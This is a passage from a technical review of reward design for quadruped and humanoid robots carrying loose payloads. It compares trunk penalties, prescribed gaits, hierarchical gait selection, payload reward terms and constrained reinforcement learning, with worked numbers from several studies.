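The score depends only on the worst moment, so it suits loads that a single jolt can dislodge, but improving other moments in the half-second does not raise it. The same language could limit the trunk directly, for example by requiring that its downward acceleration never exceed half of g. Rules in different units need scaling before a program can compare them, or a shortfall of 20 newtons will count as worse than an excess of 2 m/s². If the score is part of a weighted sum, a large enough energy saving can outweigh a broken rule.

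### Penalties for mismatched feet

Symmetry penalties need no clock or memory. They compare which feet are on the ground at each moment. *Bridge the Gap*, the study of a Unitree Go2 on a moving bridge, used this penalty for its trot:

penalty = 0.5 × (number of diagonal pairs whose feet disagree + 1 if all four feet agree)

Two feet are mismatched when one is on the ground and the other is in the air. The penalty is zero for a trot with one diagonal pair down and the other up, and 1 for rocking from the front feet to the hind feet, as in a bound. It is 0.5 when all four feet are in the air, but also when all four are on the ground, which is the safest position for a loose box.

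The real robot used an estimated 100 watts with the trot penalty, 78 with no symmetry penalty and 131 with the bound penalty, averaged over the training conditions and over the still and moving bridge. The trot may have used more energy than the gait with no symmetry penalty because the trot penalty forced the robot to step more sharply than it needed to at 0.5 m/s. In simulation on a rigid bridge, the robot without a symmetry penalty spent 34 per cent of the time on all four feet, compared with 9 per cent for the trotting robot. For a robot carrying a load, the penalty on all four feet should apply only when they are all in the air, like the corrected flight penalty.

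The robot without a symmetry penalty moved in a trot-like pattern without bouncing, and always had at least one foot on the ground. Its reward still contained the usual penalties on vertical speed, rocking and tilt, which fits the idea that trunk penalties can be enough at low speed.

A symmetry penalty can also fail to produce the intended gait. The researchers tried to train a pronk by subtracting 0.5 whenever some of the robot's four feet were on the ground and others were in the air, but the robot learned something close to a trot. All four feet were on the ground 40 per cent of the time and never all in the air, so the penalty averaged 0.3 per step. A proper pronk at three hops a second would have avoided that penalty but incurred another of about 0.45 for vertical speed. Quicker hops would have reduced the vertical-speed penalty, so it only partly explains the result. The researchers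 trained one policy per setting and suspect that chance played a part.

The trotting robot stepped about four times a second, close to twice the bridge's natural frequency, and made the bridge vibrate. A camera mount or a stack of boxes also has natural frequencies, so a designer who fixes a gait's step rate should check that it doesn't match one of them.

### Motions copied from animals

A designer can also start from recorded movement. This is a learned version of the method Tan and colleagues used in 2018 to make the Minitaur trot, in which a policy corrected a reference motion. In *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), Zhang, Miki and colleagues fitted recordings of animals walking, pacing and cantering on flat ground to the joints of an ANYmal D. They trained a low-level policy to imitate the recordings and then froze it. This frozen policy is the motion prior, a store of movements that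 steers later learning towards a certain style. A second policy learned to cross stairs, slopes and boxes by selecting among the learned motions and adding a correction to each joint.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a baseline from scratch with the same rewards. It could cross difficult terrain but tended to jump. On flat ground, its cost of transport was higher than that of both versions with the prior. The reward had no term for energy use and no separate penalty on vertical speed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the baseline's cost of transport was higher because its vertical motion was only weakly limited. They suggest that penalties on trunk acceleration or vertical speed could also have calmed the gait, but did not test this.

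This robot jumped even though jumping used more energy. The policy that Liang and colleagues trained without an energy term similarly bounced at every speed. An energy term might have discouraged the jumping here too, and Zhang and colleagues say the prior still needs to be compared with explicit energy penalties.

The weight of the penalty on joint corrections determines how closely the robot keeps to the recorded style. With weights above 10, the robot did worse on high steps and steep slopes. With weights below 0.001, it crossed them but stopped using the animal motions, even on flat ground. With the published weight of 0.1, the final policy climbed 25 cm stairs in 84 of 100 simulated attempts.

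The prior also doesn't prevent gaits that are in the recordings. When Zhang and colleagues cut the reward to five terms, the policy changed from a walk to a canter, a slow, three-beat gallop. Both gaits were in the recordings, and the simplified reward favoured the livelier one. Leaving the canter out of the training data would be sensible for a fragile load, though the joint corrections could still add vertical motion to a walk.

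### What a fixed gait costs

The main objection to prescribing one gait is that no gait is best everywhere. Humphreys and Zhou (2024), in *Learning to Adapt through Bio-Inspired Gait Strategies for Versatile Quadruped Locomotion*, point out that animals change gait with speed and terrain, while most learned controllers use only one. On grass, their Unitree A1 robot could not stay stable for a whole run when it was limited to trotting.

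DeFazio and colleagues' results show the problem on slopes. On a steep climb, the robot used 50 per cent more energy per metre when trotting than when pacing, and it fell more often, an average of 5.5 times compared with 3.1. When walking, it fell 2.7 times but moved at half the speed. The same problem arises with step frequency. Margolis and Agrawal's robot needed quick steps to sprint on slippery ground and slow, high steps to climb stairs.

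But specifying a gait can also work better than leaving it open. On simulated platforms up to 16 cm high, which none of Margolis and Agrawal's policies had encountered in training, the robot stayed up for an average of 88 per cent of each ten-second attempt when trotting and 83 per cent under the gait-free policy. Leaving the gait out of the reward does not make a robot adaptable, because training may still produce a policy that uses only one gait.

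### Letting a second policy choose

Hierarchical controllers are meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. One policy chooses the gait, and another moves the legs in whichever gait is chosen. The designer can then include energy use in the first policy's reward without weakening the second policy's ability to perform each gait.

Issa and colleagues built such a controller for the Unitree AlienGo and the smaller Go1. Their low-level policy follows foot clocks, as in Margolis and Agrawal's design. Every half-second, the high-level policy sets eleven gait parameters, including the offsets between the legs, the step frequency, the share of the stride each foot spends on the ground, and the trunk's height, roll and pitch. Its reward is

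energy score − 0.1 × (change in gait parameters)² + 0.002 × low-level reward over the half-second

The energy score rises as the robot uses less energy for the distance it covers.

They trained the low-level policy first, then froze it while the high-level policy learned. Finally, they froze the high-level policy and briefly retrained the low-level one on the gaits it actually received. On the AlienGo, the high-level policy selected a pace at low speed, a four-beat walk at moderate speed and a trot at higher speed. It could also command a pronk but did not settle on one.

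On a simulated Go1, the energy savings over a fixed trot were large. At 1 to 1.5 m/s, the cost of transport was 0.38, compared with 0.68 for both the trot from *Walk These Ways* and Liang and colleagues' single policy. At 2 to 2.5 m/s it was 0.50, compared with 0.72 for the trot and 0.83 for the single policy. Below 0.5 m/s, Liang and colleagues' policy was more efficient, at 0.57 compared with 0.76. These results answer the energy objection, at least in simulation. On rough simulated ground the robot fell in at most 0.6 per cent of runs, and the real AlienGo completed all ten trials without falling.

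When Issa and colleagues removed the energy score, the AlienGo's cost of transport on flat ground rose at least tenfold at every speed, although the low-level policy had learned the same skills. A high-level policy can evidently choose very wasteful gaits if its reward doesn't discourage them, and it could also choose gaits that are bad for a load.

Humphreys and Zhou's high-level policy selects one of eight options: standing, trotting, running, bounding, pronking, limping, ambling or hopping. Besides a low cost of transport, its reward favours low motor torque relative to each motor's limit, accurate foot timing and low external work, which they calculate from changes in the body's kinetic and potential energy. On flat ground, the policy trotted at low speed and ran at high speed. In real-world tests on grass, it used 18 per cent less energy than a constant trot and 30 per cent less than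 a constant run.

They also trained a version that considered only the cost of transport. It changed gait earlier as speed rose, which they attribute to its training on rough ground, where hopping saves energy. For a robot carrying a load, choosing gaits for efficiency can therefore bring back the gaits the designer wanted to avoid.

### Do the selection rules include the load?

Neither controller includes a load in its selection reward. Some of the terms come close, but each misses something important.

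Humphreys and Zhou's external work term, as printed, can register a stumble but not a regular pronk, even though a bobbing trunk keeps exchanging kinetic and potential energy. The formula adds up the signed energy changes over a full stride. In a steady gait, the trunk ends each stride at the same height and speed as it began, so the changes cancel however high it bounced in between. Rewarding accurate foot timing leaves a similar gap, because a perfectly timed pronk still receives the full reward.

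Issa and colleagues' high-level reward includes a small share of the low-level reward, which contains terms on trunk motion. But the orientation term compares the trunk's roll and pitch with values that the high-level policy itself commands, so if it commands a steep tilt, the low-level policy earns reward for tilting. When the AlienGo moved from flat ground onto a 20-degree slope, its trunk pitch increased. A trunk tilted as much as the slope would exceed the 19-degree limit for a box with a friction coefficient of 0.35.

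Half a second between decisions is also a long time when the load is loose. A box that accelerates from rest across the board at 1 m/s² moves 12.5 cm in that time. Issa and colleagues acknowledge that the slow updates may limit the response to sudden changes in terrain, and the same would apply to a slipping box.

*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* rewards a low pitch rate, which is the closest any of these gait-selection studies comes to a criterion for protecting the load. A pronk that keeps the body level would also satisfy it.

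A designer could rule out pronking, bounding and hopping. That would be easy in Humphreys and Zhou's controller, which chooses from named gaits. In Issa and colleagues' controller, it would mean limiting the offsets between the legs and the time each foot spends in the air. Neither team tested this. A bouncing gait can also sometimes prevent a fall, as it did over gaps. When the real A1's hind foot slipped on loose timber, the high-level policy used pronking and bounding to restore the robot's balance.

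## What changes when the payload itself is in the reward?

Trunk penalties and prescribed gaits protect a load only indirectly, by steadying the robot underneath it. A designer can instead add a payload term, which scores the load's position, speed or acceleration. The gait affects this term only through the load's motion. The term penalizes a smooth-looking trot that lets a box creep towards an edge, but not a bounce that leaves the box in place.

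Namura and colleagues at Fujitsu give their robot up to 2 points per step for keeping a box centred on a board 40 cm square. The reward falls in proportion to the box's distance from the centre and reaches zero at 28 cm, the distance to a corner. In the earlier invented example, a bounce that saved 10 watts earned 0.1 more per step than a trot. With this payload term added, the trot earns more if the bounce leaves the box, on average, over 1.4 cm further from the centre than the trot does. If a rubber mat holds the box in place, the bounce still earns more, which is the right result unless the shocks damage the contents.

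### How can a reward use what the robot cannot sense?

A payload term in the reward can use the box's exact position, speed, mass and friction at every step, even though a Unitree Go2 has no sensor that measures where a box sits on its back. Only the training program computes the reward, and that program simulates the box as well as the robot. When training ends, engineers discard the reward and copy only the policy to the robot. Researchers call data that exist in the simulator but not on the robot privileged information.

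PPO can also use these data to judge commands. A second network, the critic, predicts the return the policy usually gets from each situation. Engineers discard the critic after training too. Namura and colleagues give their critic 195 numbers, including the full state of both boxes, while their policy receives only 45, none of which describes the boxes.

The policy still has to infer what the box is doing. In a common method, a teacher network compresses the privileged data into a short summary, and a student network learns to reproduce the summary from the robot's recent sensor readings. This works only if the load measurably affects those readings. On a 15 kg robot, a 4 kg box that slides 5 cm moves the combined centre of mass by about 1 cm. A 100-gram cup sliding the same distance moves it by 0.3 mm, which the robot probably can't detect. A reward can therefore include a light object that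 the finished robot can't detect.

### Two loose boxes on a board

Namura and colleagues call their method PAMORT, short for Payload-Adaptive Multi-Objective Reinforcement learning for Transportation. They fixed a flat board without raised edges to a Go2 and stacked two boxes on it. During training, the lower box weighed between 0.2 and 4 kg and the upper one between 0.1 and 2 kg. Friction coefficients went as low as 0.15, at which a box starts to slide on an 8.5-degree slope.

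| Payload term | Lower box | Upper box |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the centre of the support | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Acceleration along the support | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| First drop, subtracted once | −150 | −100 |

The upper box's support is the lower box, so the terms also discourage the stack from drifting apart.

A robot that drops a box already loses the alignment reward for it, and the drop penalties add to that loss. A perfectly centred lower box earns 2 per step, or about 200 in discounted return if it stays there indefinitely. Dropping it forfeits that reward and incurs a penalty of 150. Training continues after a drop, with the alignment and acceleration terms for the lost box switched off, so a policy trained mainly for speed can keep learning to walk.

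### Why the board should sometimes lean

A level board is best when the robot stands still or moves at constant speed. When the robot accelerates, leaning in the direction of acceleration reduces the friction the box needs to stay in place. If the robot accelerates forwards at 4 m/s² with the board level, the box needs a friction coefficient of 0.41 to keep up, so a box with a coefficient of 0.35 slides backwards. If the robot lowers its nose by 7 degrees, gravity pulls the box forwards along the board and the required coefficient drops to 0.27. A penalty on tilt discourages this helpful lean.

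The acceleration term uses

u = (g_xy − a_xy) ÷ g

where a_xy is the box's acceleration along the board, g_xy is the part of gravity that acts along the board, and g is 9.81 m/s². The length of u is the friction force on the box divided by the box's weight. It is zero when gravity alone supplies the acceleration. For a centred box, the penalty before weighting is the square of that length. Braking at 3 m/s² on a level board subtracts 0.23 per step for the lower box, and a lean of 7 degrees in the right direction reduces this to about 0.08.

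For a box that has already moved off centre, Namura and colleagues add a restoring target:

u* = −(2 ÷ g) × (offset ÷ 28 cm)

penalty = [½ × (|u| + |u − u*|)]²

The target points back towards the centre. If a box sits 10 cm off centre on a stationary robot, the target corresponds to a tilt of about 4 degrees, with the centre of the board downhill from the box. The penalty is the same for any tilt from level to 4 degrees in that direction, because |u| + |u − u*| equals |u*| throughout that range. Tilting 4 degrees the wrong way makes the penalty nine times larger. The penalty therefore doesn't favour a restoring tilt over a level board, and the incentive to move the box back comes from the alignment term.

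A 4-degree tilt alone is too small to make a box with a friction coefficient of 0.35 slide, so it probably works together with the shaking of the gait. When a step brings the box close to sliding, the tilt makes it more likely to slip towards the centre than towards the edge.

Namura and colleagues recorded the trunk's pitch while the real robot crossed a 44 per cent (24-degree) slope. A board parallel to that slope would exceed the 19-degree sliding limit for their lower box, which had a friction coefficient of 0.35. The robot kept its trunk within about 7 degrees of horizontal. It lowered its nose when it started walking and raised it after the descent, as the acceleration term predicts, though the recording covers only one run.

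Neither the alignment term nor the acceleration term measures vertical motion. A robot could pronk with a level trunk at constant speed without losing reward from either term until the box shifted or fell. The reward still includes the usual penalty on vertical speed, but Namura and colleagues put it among the locomotion terms, whose weight can change.

### One policy for many trade-offs

The reward has a *move* group of 17 terms and a *payload* group of the six terms in the table. The move group includes speed tracking, penalties on torque and jerky commands, and penalties on vertical speed and rocking at the usual weights. It has no penalty on tilt.

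At the start of each attempt, the training program draws a reward weight for the payload at random between 0 and 1, gives the remainder to the move group, and keeps both weights fixed until the attempt ends. The policy receives the two weights as extra inputs, so it learns a range of behaviours, from cautious carrying to fast walking, and an operator can choose among them after training. Researchers call such a policy preference-conditioned.

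PPO estimates separately how much each command improved the move return and the payload return, then combines the two estimates using the weights. If leaning into a turn improves the payload return by 1 unit and worsens the move return by 0.6, equal weights give a combined value of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so PPO makes the lean more likely. A payload weight of 0.25 and a move weight of 0.75 give 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.2, so PPO makes the lean less likely. Before these estimates are made, the program rescales each group's rewards by that group's running statistics so that the group with the larger numbers doesn't dominate.

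Training on progressively harder ground needed a similar adjustment. Programs usually move a robot to harder terrain once it has walked far enough, but a robot with a high payload weight walks slowly on purpose. Namura and colleagues therefore combine the distance covered with the distance covered before the first drop:

score = (move progress)^(move weight) × (payload progress)^(payload weight)

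A robot that covers the full distance but loses a box halfway scores 0.87 with a payload weight of 0.2, which is enough to move it to harder terrain. With a payload weight of 0.8, it scores 0.57 and stays at the same level.

After this training, the team froze the policy and trained a second network, the weight adjuster, to choose the weights while the robot moves. It uses the robot's own sensor readings and updates the weights every 0.08 seconds. A box that accelerates across the board at 1 m/s² moves 3 mm in that time. Issa and colleagues' controller chooses a gait every half-second, during which the same box would move 12.5 cm. The adjuster's reward includes terms for speed tracking, alignment and acceleration, plus a penalty for abrupt changes in the weights. An attempt ends if a box falls.

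In the recorded slope crossing, the payload weight was about 0.95 while the robot stood still. It fell to between 0.5 and 0.7 on flat ground, rose to about 0.8 on the climb and reached about 0.9 on the descent.

### How often did the boxes stay on?

Namura and colleagues compared PAMORT with TAR\*, their extension of an existing method for walking on rough ground. TAR\* also had the alignment and acceleration terms, with the same weights as in the table. It summed all its reward terms and ended an attempt when a box fell, instead of subtracting a drop penalty. The comparison therefore tests a way of balancing payload terms against locomotion, not whether payload terms help at all.

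In simulation, the robot had to cover 10 metres within 15 seconds without falling or losing a box. The team ran 100 trials at each of ten difficulty levels on nine types of terrain. The hardest level was 1.5 times as difficult as anything in training. The table gives the average success rates.

| Boxes carried | TAR\* | PAMORT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| One | 0.723 | 0.758 |
| Two, as in training | 0.650 | 0.687 |
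| Three | 0.530 | 0.550 |

The PAMORT robot failed in a fifth of trials even without boxes, so many of its failures with boxes may have come from the terrain. It also beat TAR\* by 0.019 without boxes, about half its lead with two boxes, so part of its advantage may come from better walking. The main PAMORT policy trained on 16,384 simulated robots at once and TAR\* on 8,192, which could also have helped.

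PAMORT's lead was largest on climbs. With two boxes, it raised success from 0.585 to 0.660 going up wide stairs and from 0.363 to 0.427 going up narrow stairs. It did worse on random rough ground (0.616 compared with 0.625) and on downhill slopes (0.782 compared with 0.809). The paper's text also lists descending narrow stairs as an exception, but PAMORT's average there was higher (0.729 compared with 0.714). With three boxes, PAMORT did worse on all three of these terrains.

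The difference was bigger on the real Go2. The team built slopes and steps from wooden pallets and ran ten trials for each of eight tasks. In each trial, the robot went up and then down. The table shows the number of successes out of ten.

| Controller and load | 38% slope | 44% slope | 16 cm step | 20 cm step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMORT, two boxes | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| TAR\*, two boxes | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
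| PAMORT, three boxes | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| TAR\*, three boxes | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Overall, PAMORT succeeded in 68 of 80 trials (0.850) and TAR\* in 54 (0.675). If the two controllers were equally good, a gap that wide would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. The single-task results are much less certain, and PAMORT lost to TAR\* by only one trial on the 20 cm step with three boxes.

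Changing the weights during a run seems more convenient than essential. Namura and colleagues searched for the best fixed weights for each combination of terrain and number of boxes. Those averaged 0.738 across all four payload counts, compared with 0.699 for the weight adjuster. But finding them requires testing many weights on every terrain in advance, which a delivery robot's owner could rarely do.

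### What happens when payload terms count for little?

Before adding the weight adjuster, the team tested the policy at 21 fixed weights for the payload reward terms, from 0 to 1. Below 0.4, the policy frequently dropped the boxes, even though the move group's usual penalties on vertical speed and rocking counted for more as the payload weight fell. Because a drop ended the test, the policy then earned less from both the move and payload groups.

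This is some of the best available evidence that standard trunk penalties can't replace payload terms. But it comes from rough ground, with slopes of up to 60 per cent and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, where a robot could drop a loose box in almost any gait. The paper doesn't report which gaits the policy used at low payload weights, so the drops can't be attributed to bouncing. The move group also lacked a tilt penalty, which might have kept more boxes from falling on the slopes.

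The policy's training may also have contributed, because at low payload weights it had practised walking on after losing its boxes. The team trained three versions of TAR\* with the payload terms reduced to 75, 50 and 25 per cent of their original weights. The returns of these versions were close to the best that the PAMORT policy achieved for the same balance between moving and carrying. Even a quarter of the original payload weights may therefore be enough when every drop ends the attempt. A version of TAR\* with no payload terms, trained with the same boxes on the same terrain, would show how much those terms contribute.

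### A load that people push

*Feeling Through the Load* comes closer to such a comparison. Its starting point is FACET, an existing controller that makes a robot yield to a push as if it were a mass on a damped spring. FACET's reward has no term for keeping a loose load on board, so the researchers added four:

- *margin* is highest when the load is centred and falls smoothly towards the edges
- *slip* subtracts the square of the load's horizontal speed relative to the trunk
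- *retention* gives a bonus at every step while the load is within set limits of height and distance
- *level* falls as the trunk tilts

The payload's position and speed indicate different risks. A box 5 cm off centre and at rest may be safe, while a box at the centre moving at 0.5 m/s needs an immediate response. The paper gives the four weights only as symbols, so readers cannot calculate how much sliding a better response to a push would offset in the reward.

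The researchers simulated a Go2 with loads of 2, 4 and 6 kg. They pushed each load for two seconds with a force of 6 to 30 newtons and then allowed three seconds for recovery. With the original FACET policy, the robot or the load failed in 52.9 per cent of trials. With FACET-L, a version trained for this task with the four payload terms, 21.6 per cent failed. The drop suggests that payload terms can greatly reduce failures, but FACET-L also had training matched to the loose load, which may account for some of the improvement.

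Their full controller adds a network that estimates the force on the load from the robot's joints, motion sensor, motor torques and foot loads. This reduced failures only slightly further, to 19.8 per cent. Giving the policy the true force from the simulator reduced them to 19.1 per cent. The estimate mainly improved how the robot yielded. The full controller moved 83 per cent as far as the spring model prescribed, compared with 70 per cent for FACET-L. A cruder force estimate, calculated from the equations of motion, raised failures to 33.5 per cent, so an inaccurate estimate can be worse than none.

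The remaining failures were most common when a strong force acted on a light load, and some of them may be unavoidable. If the friction coefficient is 0.35, friction on a 2 kg box can reach only 6.9 newtons. A 30-newton push then accelerates the box at about 11.6 m/s², and the robot would have to accelerate almost as fast to stay underneath it.

On a real Go2 carrying a 4 kg load at 0.25 m/s, the team compared the full controller with FACET-L. In straight walking, the full controller had a lower mean tilt (1.7 degrees versus 2.1) but a higher peak (7.4 versus 6.1). When someone pushed the load to redirect the robot, peak tilt averaged 13.4 degrees with the full controller and 8.4 with FACET-L. Both policies had the payload terms, so these trials don't show how those terms affect a real robot. The published real-world measurements cover speed, path and tilt, but not drop rate.

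### Loads that roll or slide freely

A cylinder lying across a robot's back can roll off long before a box would slide. In *LocoTouch*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree Go1 to carry cylinders, with a penalty of 50 per metre of offset from the centre. A cylinder 1 cm off centre therefore subtracts 0.5, half the maximum reward for following the forward and sideways speed command. Smaller penalties cover the cylinder's vertical speed and its rolling. A further penalty of 50 per step applies when the cylinder moves too far or too fast.

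That last penalty could encourage the policy to drop the cylinder, because a drop ends the attempt and stops the losses. At each step in danger, the penalty is far larger than the survival bonus of 10. By a rough calculation with γ = 0.99, a rescue is worthwhile only if it takes less than about half a second. In practice this seems to have mattered little, since the teacher policy kept the cylinder on board in 99.8 per cent of simulated ten-second trips.

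Lin and colleagues also reward a trot, in which diagonal feet land together and neighbouring feet alternate, without fixing its timing. While a diagonal pair is in the air, its share of the reward also depends on how well the robot follows its command and balances the object. In a test on the real robot, the robot began stepping faster when the cylinder slid backwards, although the commanded speed had not changed. It also pitched its trunk to counter the cylinder's movement.

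Their ablations show that a payload term can be useless if the policy has no information about the load. A teacher policy that was not given the object's position and motion succeeded in 0.0 per cent of trips. The final policy, which used a pad of 221 pressure sensors on the robot's back, succeeded in 96.4 per cent of trips with the pad's readings and 0.0 per cent without them. A policy trained only to walk succeeded in 0.03 per cent.

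PAMORT needed no such pad, probably because its loads were different. A box held by friction usually stays put while the robot reacts to its own movement, but a cylinder starts rolling at the slightest tilt, so the robot has to respond to the cylinder. The pad also let the real robot carry objects as light as 30 grams, which would hardly affect its joints. The robot carried cylinders for up to 60 metres without a failure, but only on flat ground.

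Chang, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Robustness*, tried to do without a load sensor even for very slippery loads. They fixed a plate to a simulated Go2 and placed a cube on it, with a mass of up to 8 kg and a friction coefficient between 0.001 and 0.2. Their payload term is

2 ÷ (1 + speed of the load relative to the trunk)

with the speed in metres per second. A stationary load earns 2 per step, and one sliding at 1 m/s earns 1. The term does not depend on position, so a load that has come to rest against the side of a crate earns the full amount.

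The robot learned to keep its trunk level even though the reward has no penalty on tilt. This is consistent with the low friction between the load and the plate. With a friction coefficient of 0.01, a robot moving at constant speed can tilt the plate by only about 0.6 degrees before the load slides. A payload term can keep the trunk level when the load would otherwise slide and still let the robot lean when it accelerates.

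Chang and colleagues compared four policies, all trained with a loose load on the plate. The first had no reward term for the load and no information about it. The second had the reward term, and its critic and teacher network received the load's state. The third, their own, added a network that estimates the load's position, speed, mass and friction from the last 15 sensor readings (0.3 seconds). The fourth received the true values from the simulator.

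With a 7 kg load at a commanded 1 m/s, the team's policy, which used an estimator, kept the load and trunk steadier than the policies without one, and nearly as steady as the policy given the true values. The policy that was rewarded for a steady load but had no estimator fell on rough ground, so the reward alone was not enough, as in *LocoTouch*. On a 26-degree slope, the estimator gave no clear advantage. The real robot crossed a soft step with a 4 kg lead ball rolling in its crate, but the team reports no success rate for the real trials.

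Other work uses a container to keep the load on board, so the controller can concentrate on balancing the robot as the weight shifts. *MULE* (Kurva and Kolathaya, 2025) combines a nominal policy for ordinary walking with an adaptive policy for changing payloads and terrain. Namura and colleagues group *MULE* with research on loads that move inside containers.

### A tray in a humanoid's hands

The difference between a steady support and a steady load is easier to see on a two-legged robot. In *SteadyTray*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in three stages to carry an object on a tray. The robot first learned to walk. It then learned to hold the tray, with rewards for keeping it upright and limiting its vertical speed, roll rate and pitch rate. The last stage added rewards for keeping the object upright (weight 1.0) and in contact with the tray (weight 0.05).

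They also switched off the rewards for low vertical speed and slow rotation of the tray. This gave the robot more freedom to move the tray when the object needed it. The upright term suits their loads, which are mostly tall and narrow. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a cylinder 6 cm wide and 15 cm tall tips before it slides, because tipping takes an acceleration of about 3.9 m/s² and sliding takes 4.9 m/s².

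The last stage left the walking policy frozen and trained a second network to correct it. The researchers compared the corrected policy with the second-stage policy and with a single policy that learned everything at once. The table gives success rates for 20-second simulated walks, in which the object had to stay upright and on the tray.

| Policy | Walking, % | Pushes on the robot, % | Pushes on the object, % |
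|---|---|---|---|
| Tray rewards only | 47.4 | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| All rewards in one policy | 89.1 | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| Frozen policy plus correction | 95.9–96.9 | 72.5–84.6 | 70.7–74.6 |

The policy with tray rewards let the object tip or fall in more than half of the walks, even without pushes. It resembles a quadruped policy trained with trunk penalties but no payload terms. However, the other policies differed in more than their rewards, because they also received the object's position and orientation, while this one had no information about the object.

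The single policy earned about as much total reward as the corrected one, but more of it came from walking and less from keeping the object upright. Large speed terms can cause the same imbalance in a weighted sum. Huang and colleagues avoided it by freezing the walking skill, while Namura and colleagues put payload terms in a separate group. The real robot used a camera in its head to track a marker on the object, and it carried items including a water-filled wine glass and medical tools.

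They also handled drops much as PAMORT did, continuing training for a second after the object fell or tipped too far so that the policy could learn to keep walking. Without this practice, a robot that suddenly receives unfamiliar readings from a lost object might move erratically.

### Payload terms for a mounted sensor

Reward terms for alignment, slip and retention do not protect a bolted camera or laser scanner. A payload term for a camera would have to use the camera's own motion. The simulator could use the earlier blur formula to calculate the blur in pixels at each exposure, then subtract it from the reward. None of the payload studies here tried that.

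For a camera fixed rigidly to the trunk, a penalty on image blur would be close to the usual penalty on roll and pitch rates, but its weight would be easier to choose. An engineer can decide that 2 pixels of blur are acceptable and 9 are not, whereas a weight of 0.05 on squared rotation rate has no obvious connection with image quality.

### The energy term in these experiments

Namura, Chang and Huang's teams all use a weight of 0.00002 on the joints' power or energy. If power is measured in watts, saving 10 watts adds 0.0002 to the reward per step. Fu and colleagues' bouncing robot had a weight of 0.04, 2,000 times larger. The first three teams' rewards also penalise torque, but only at the usual weight or below, so a risky gait that saved energy would have earned their robots little extra reward.

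The hypothetical bouncing gait leads by 0.1 reward per step. The amount of load movement that would cancel this lead under each published payload term gives a rough idea of how strongly that term would discourage the gait.

| Payload term | Load movement that subtracts 0.1 per step |
|---|---|
| Namura and colleagues, lower-box alignment | 1.4 cm off centre |
| Lin and colleagues, object position | 2 mm off centre |
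| Chang and colleagues, load speed | Sliding at 0.05 m/s |
| Huang and colleagues, object upright | Leaning by 9 degrees |

With Fu and colleagues' energy weight, the same 10-watt saving would add 0.4 to the reward per step. If this energy term were simply added to Namura and colleagues' alignment term, the robot could save 10 watts, let the lower box sit 5.7 cm further off centre, and still earn a higher total reward.

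## Can load safety be a limit instead of one more weighted term?

When a reward adds an energy term to a payload term, each watt saved makes up for a fixed amount of load movement. With Fu and colleagues' energy weight and Namura and colleagues' alignment term, saving 50 watts makes up for losing the whole alignment reward. The drop penalty of 150 raises that threshold to about 88 watts when γ = 0.99, so a gait that saved more than this would earn more by dropping the lower box at once than by keeping it centred. Doubling the energy weight lowers the threshold to about 44 watts, even though the payload term has not changed.

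A larger weight on the payload term raises these figures, and PAMORT's adjustable weights vary them during a run, but a large enough energy saving can still outweigh the loss of the box. A designer who would not accept a lost box for any energy saving can instead limit how much the robot may disturb the load, and train it to maximise the reward within that limit.

### A weight that adjusts itself

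Constrained reinforcement learning states the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected discounted return. C(π) is the expected discounted sum of a separate cost, such as the load's acceleration, and d is the limit. Lowering C(π) further below d does not itself improve the objective, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding d.

PPO has no built-in way to respect a limit. A common solution is to turn the problem into one that PPO can handle, using the Lagrangian:

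L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, called the multiplier, this is an ordinary weighted sum. But the training program also changes λ after every update of the policy:

new λ = max(0, λ + β × (C(π) − d))

where β is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained a humanoid robot this way. (Their paper prints a minus sign before β, which would lower the weight after a breach. Their text describes the multiplier rising, so this is presumably a misprint.)

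In the earlier invented example, the bounce saves 10 watts and scores 0.1 more per step than the trot. Its mean squared vertical speed is 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for the trot. Suppose the designer limits mean squared vertical speed to 0.05 and sets β to 0.1. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.02 at each update while the robot bounces. After 21 updates, λ passes 0.40 and the trot scores higher. If the designer later doubles the energy weight, λ climbs to about 0.81 without manual retuning.

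The example also shows a weakness. Once the robot trots, it is well below the limit, so λ slowly falls until bouncing scores higher again. Over time the robot bounces in about a fifth of the updates. This is partly because the limit applies to an average, which permits some bouncing. A policy that bounces 19 per cent of the time and trots otherwise meets the limit exactly and earns slightly more than one that always trots.

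### A limit set from the load's friction

A payload weight has no natural value, but the designer can calculate a limit. Take the box with a friction coefficient of 0.35 and use 0.28, to leave a margin of 20 per cent. By the sliding formula, the board under the box must satisfy

horizontal acceleration ≤ 0.28 × (g + upward acceleration)

At constant height this allows 2.7 m/s².

Surprisingly, this limit does not rule out flight. In free fall both sides are zero, so the condition holds even though the box will land hard. A second limit has to cover this case:

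downward acceleration ≤ g ÷ 2

A pronk breaks the limit in every stride. The trunk in the earlier example, which bobs 1 cm either way four times a second, also breaks it and would have to bob no more than 7.8 mm either way to pass. The designer should check that the robot can meet the limit at the speeds it needs, because the formula does not include the robot's capabilities.

The simulator can compute both quantities at every step from the motion of the board the box sits on, without simulating the box itself. This is a simpler starting point than a payload term, although it depends on a good estimate of friction.

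### Average limits and peak limits

A limit on average acceleration would protect the box poorly because a brief jolt may barely raise the average. In the earlier example, a second of shaking at 2 m/s² with one jolt at 20 m/s² averages 2.2 m/s², which is below the limit of 2.7 m/s².

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of limit. An average constraint keeps the mean of a physical quantity below a threshold. A probabilistic constraint scores each time step 1 if something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the share of time steps with a breach. For the box, a breach would be any time step that exceeds either of the two acceleration limits.

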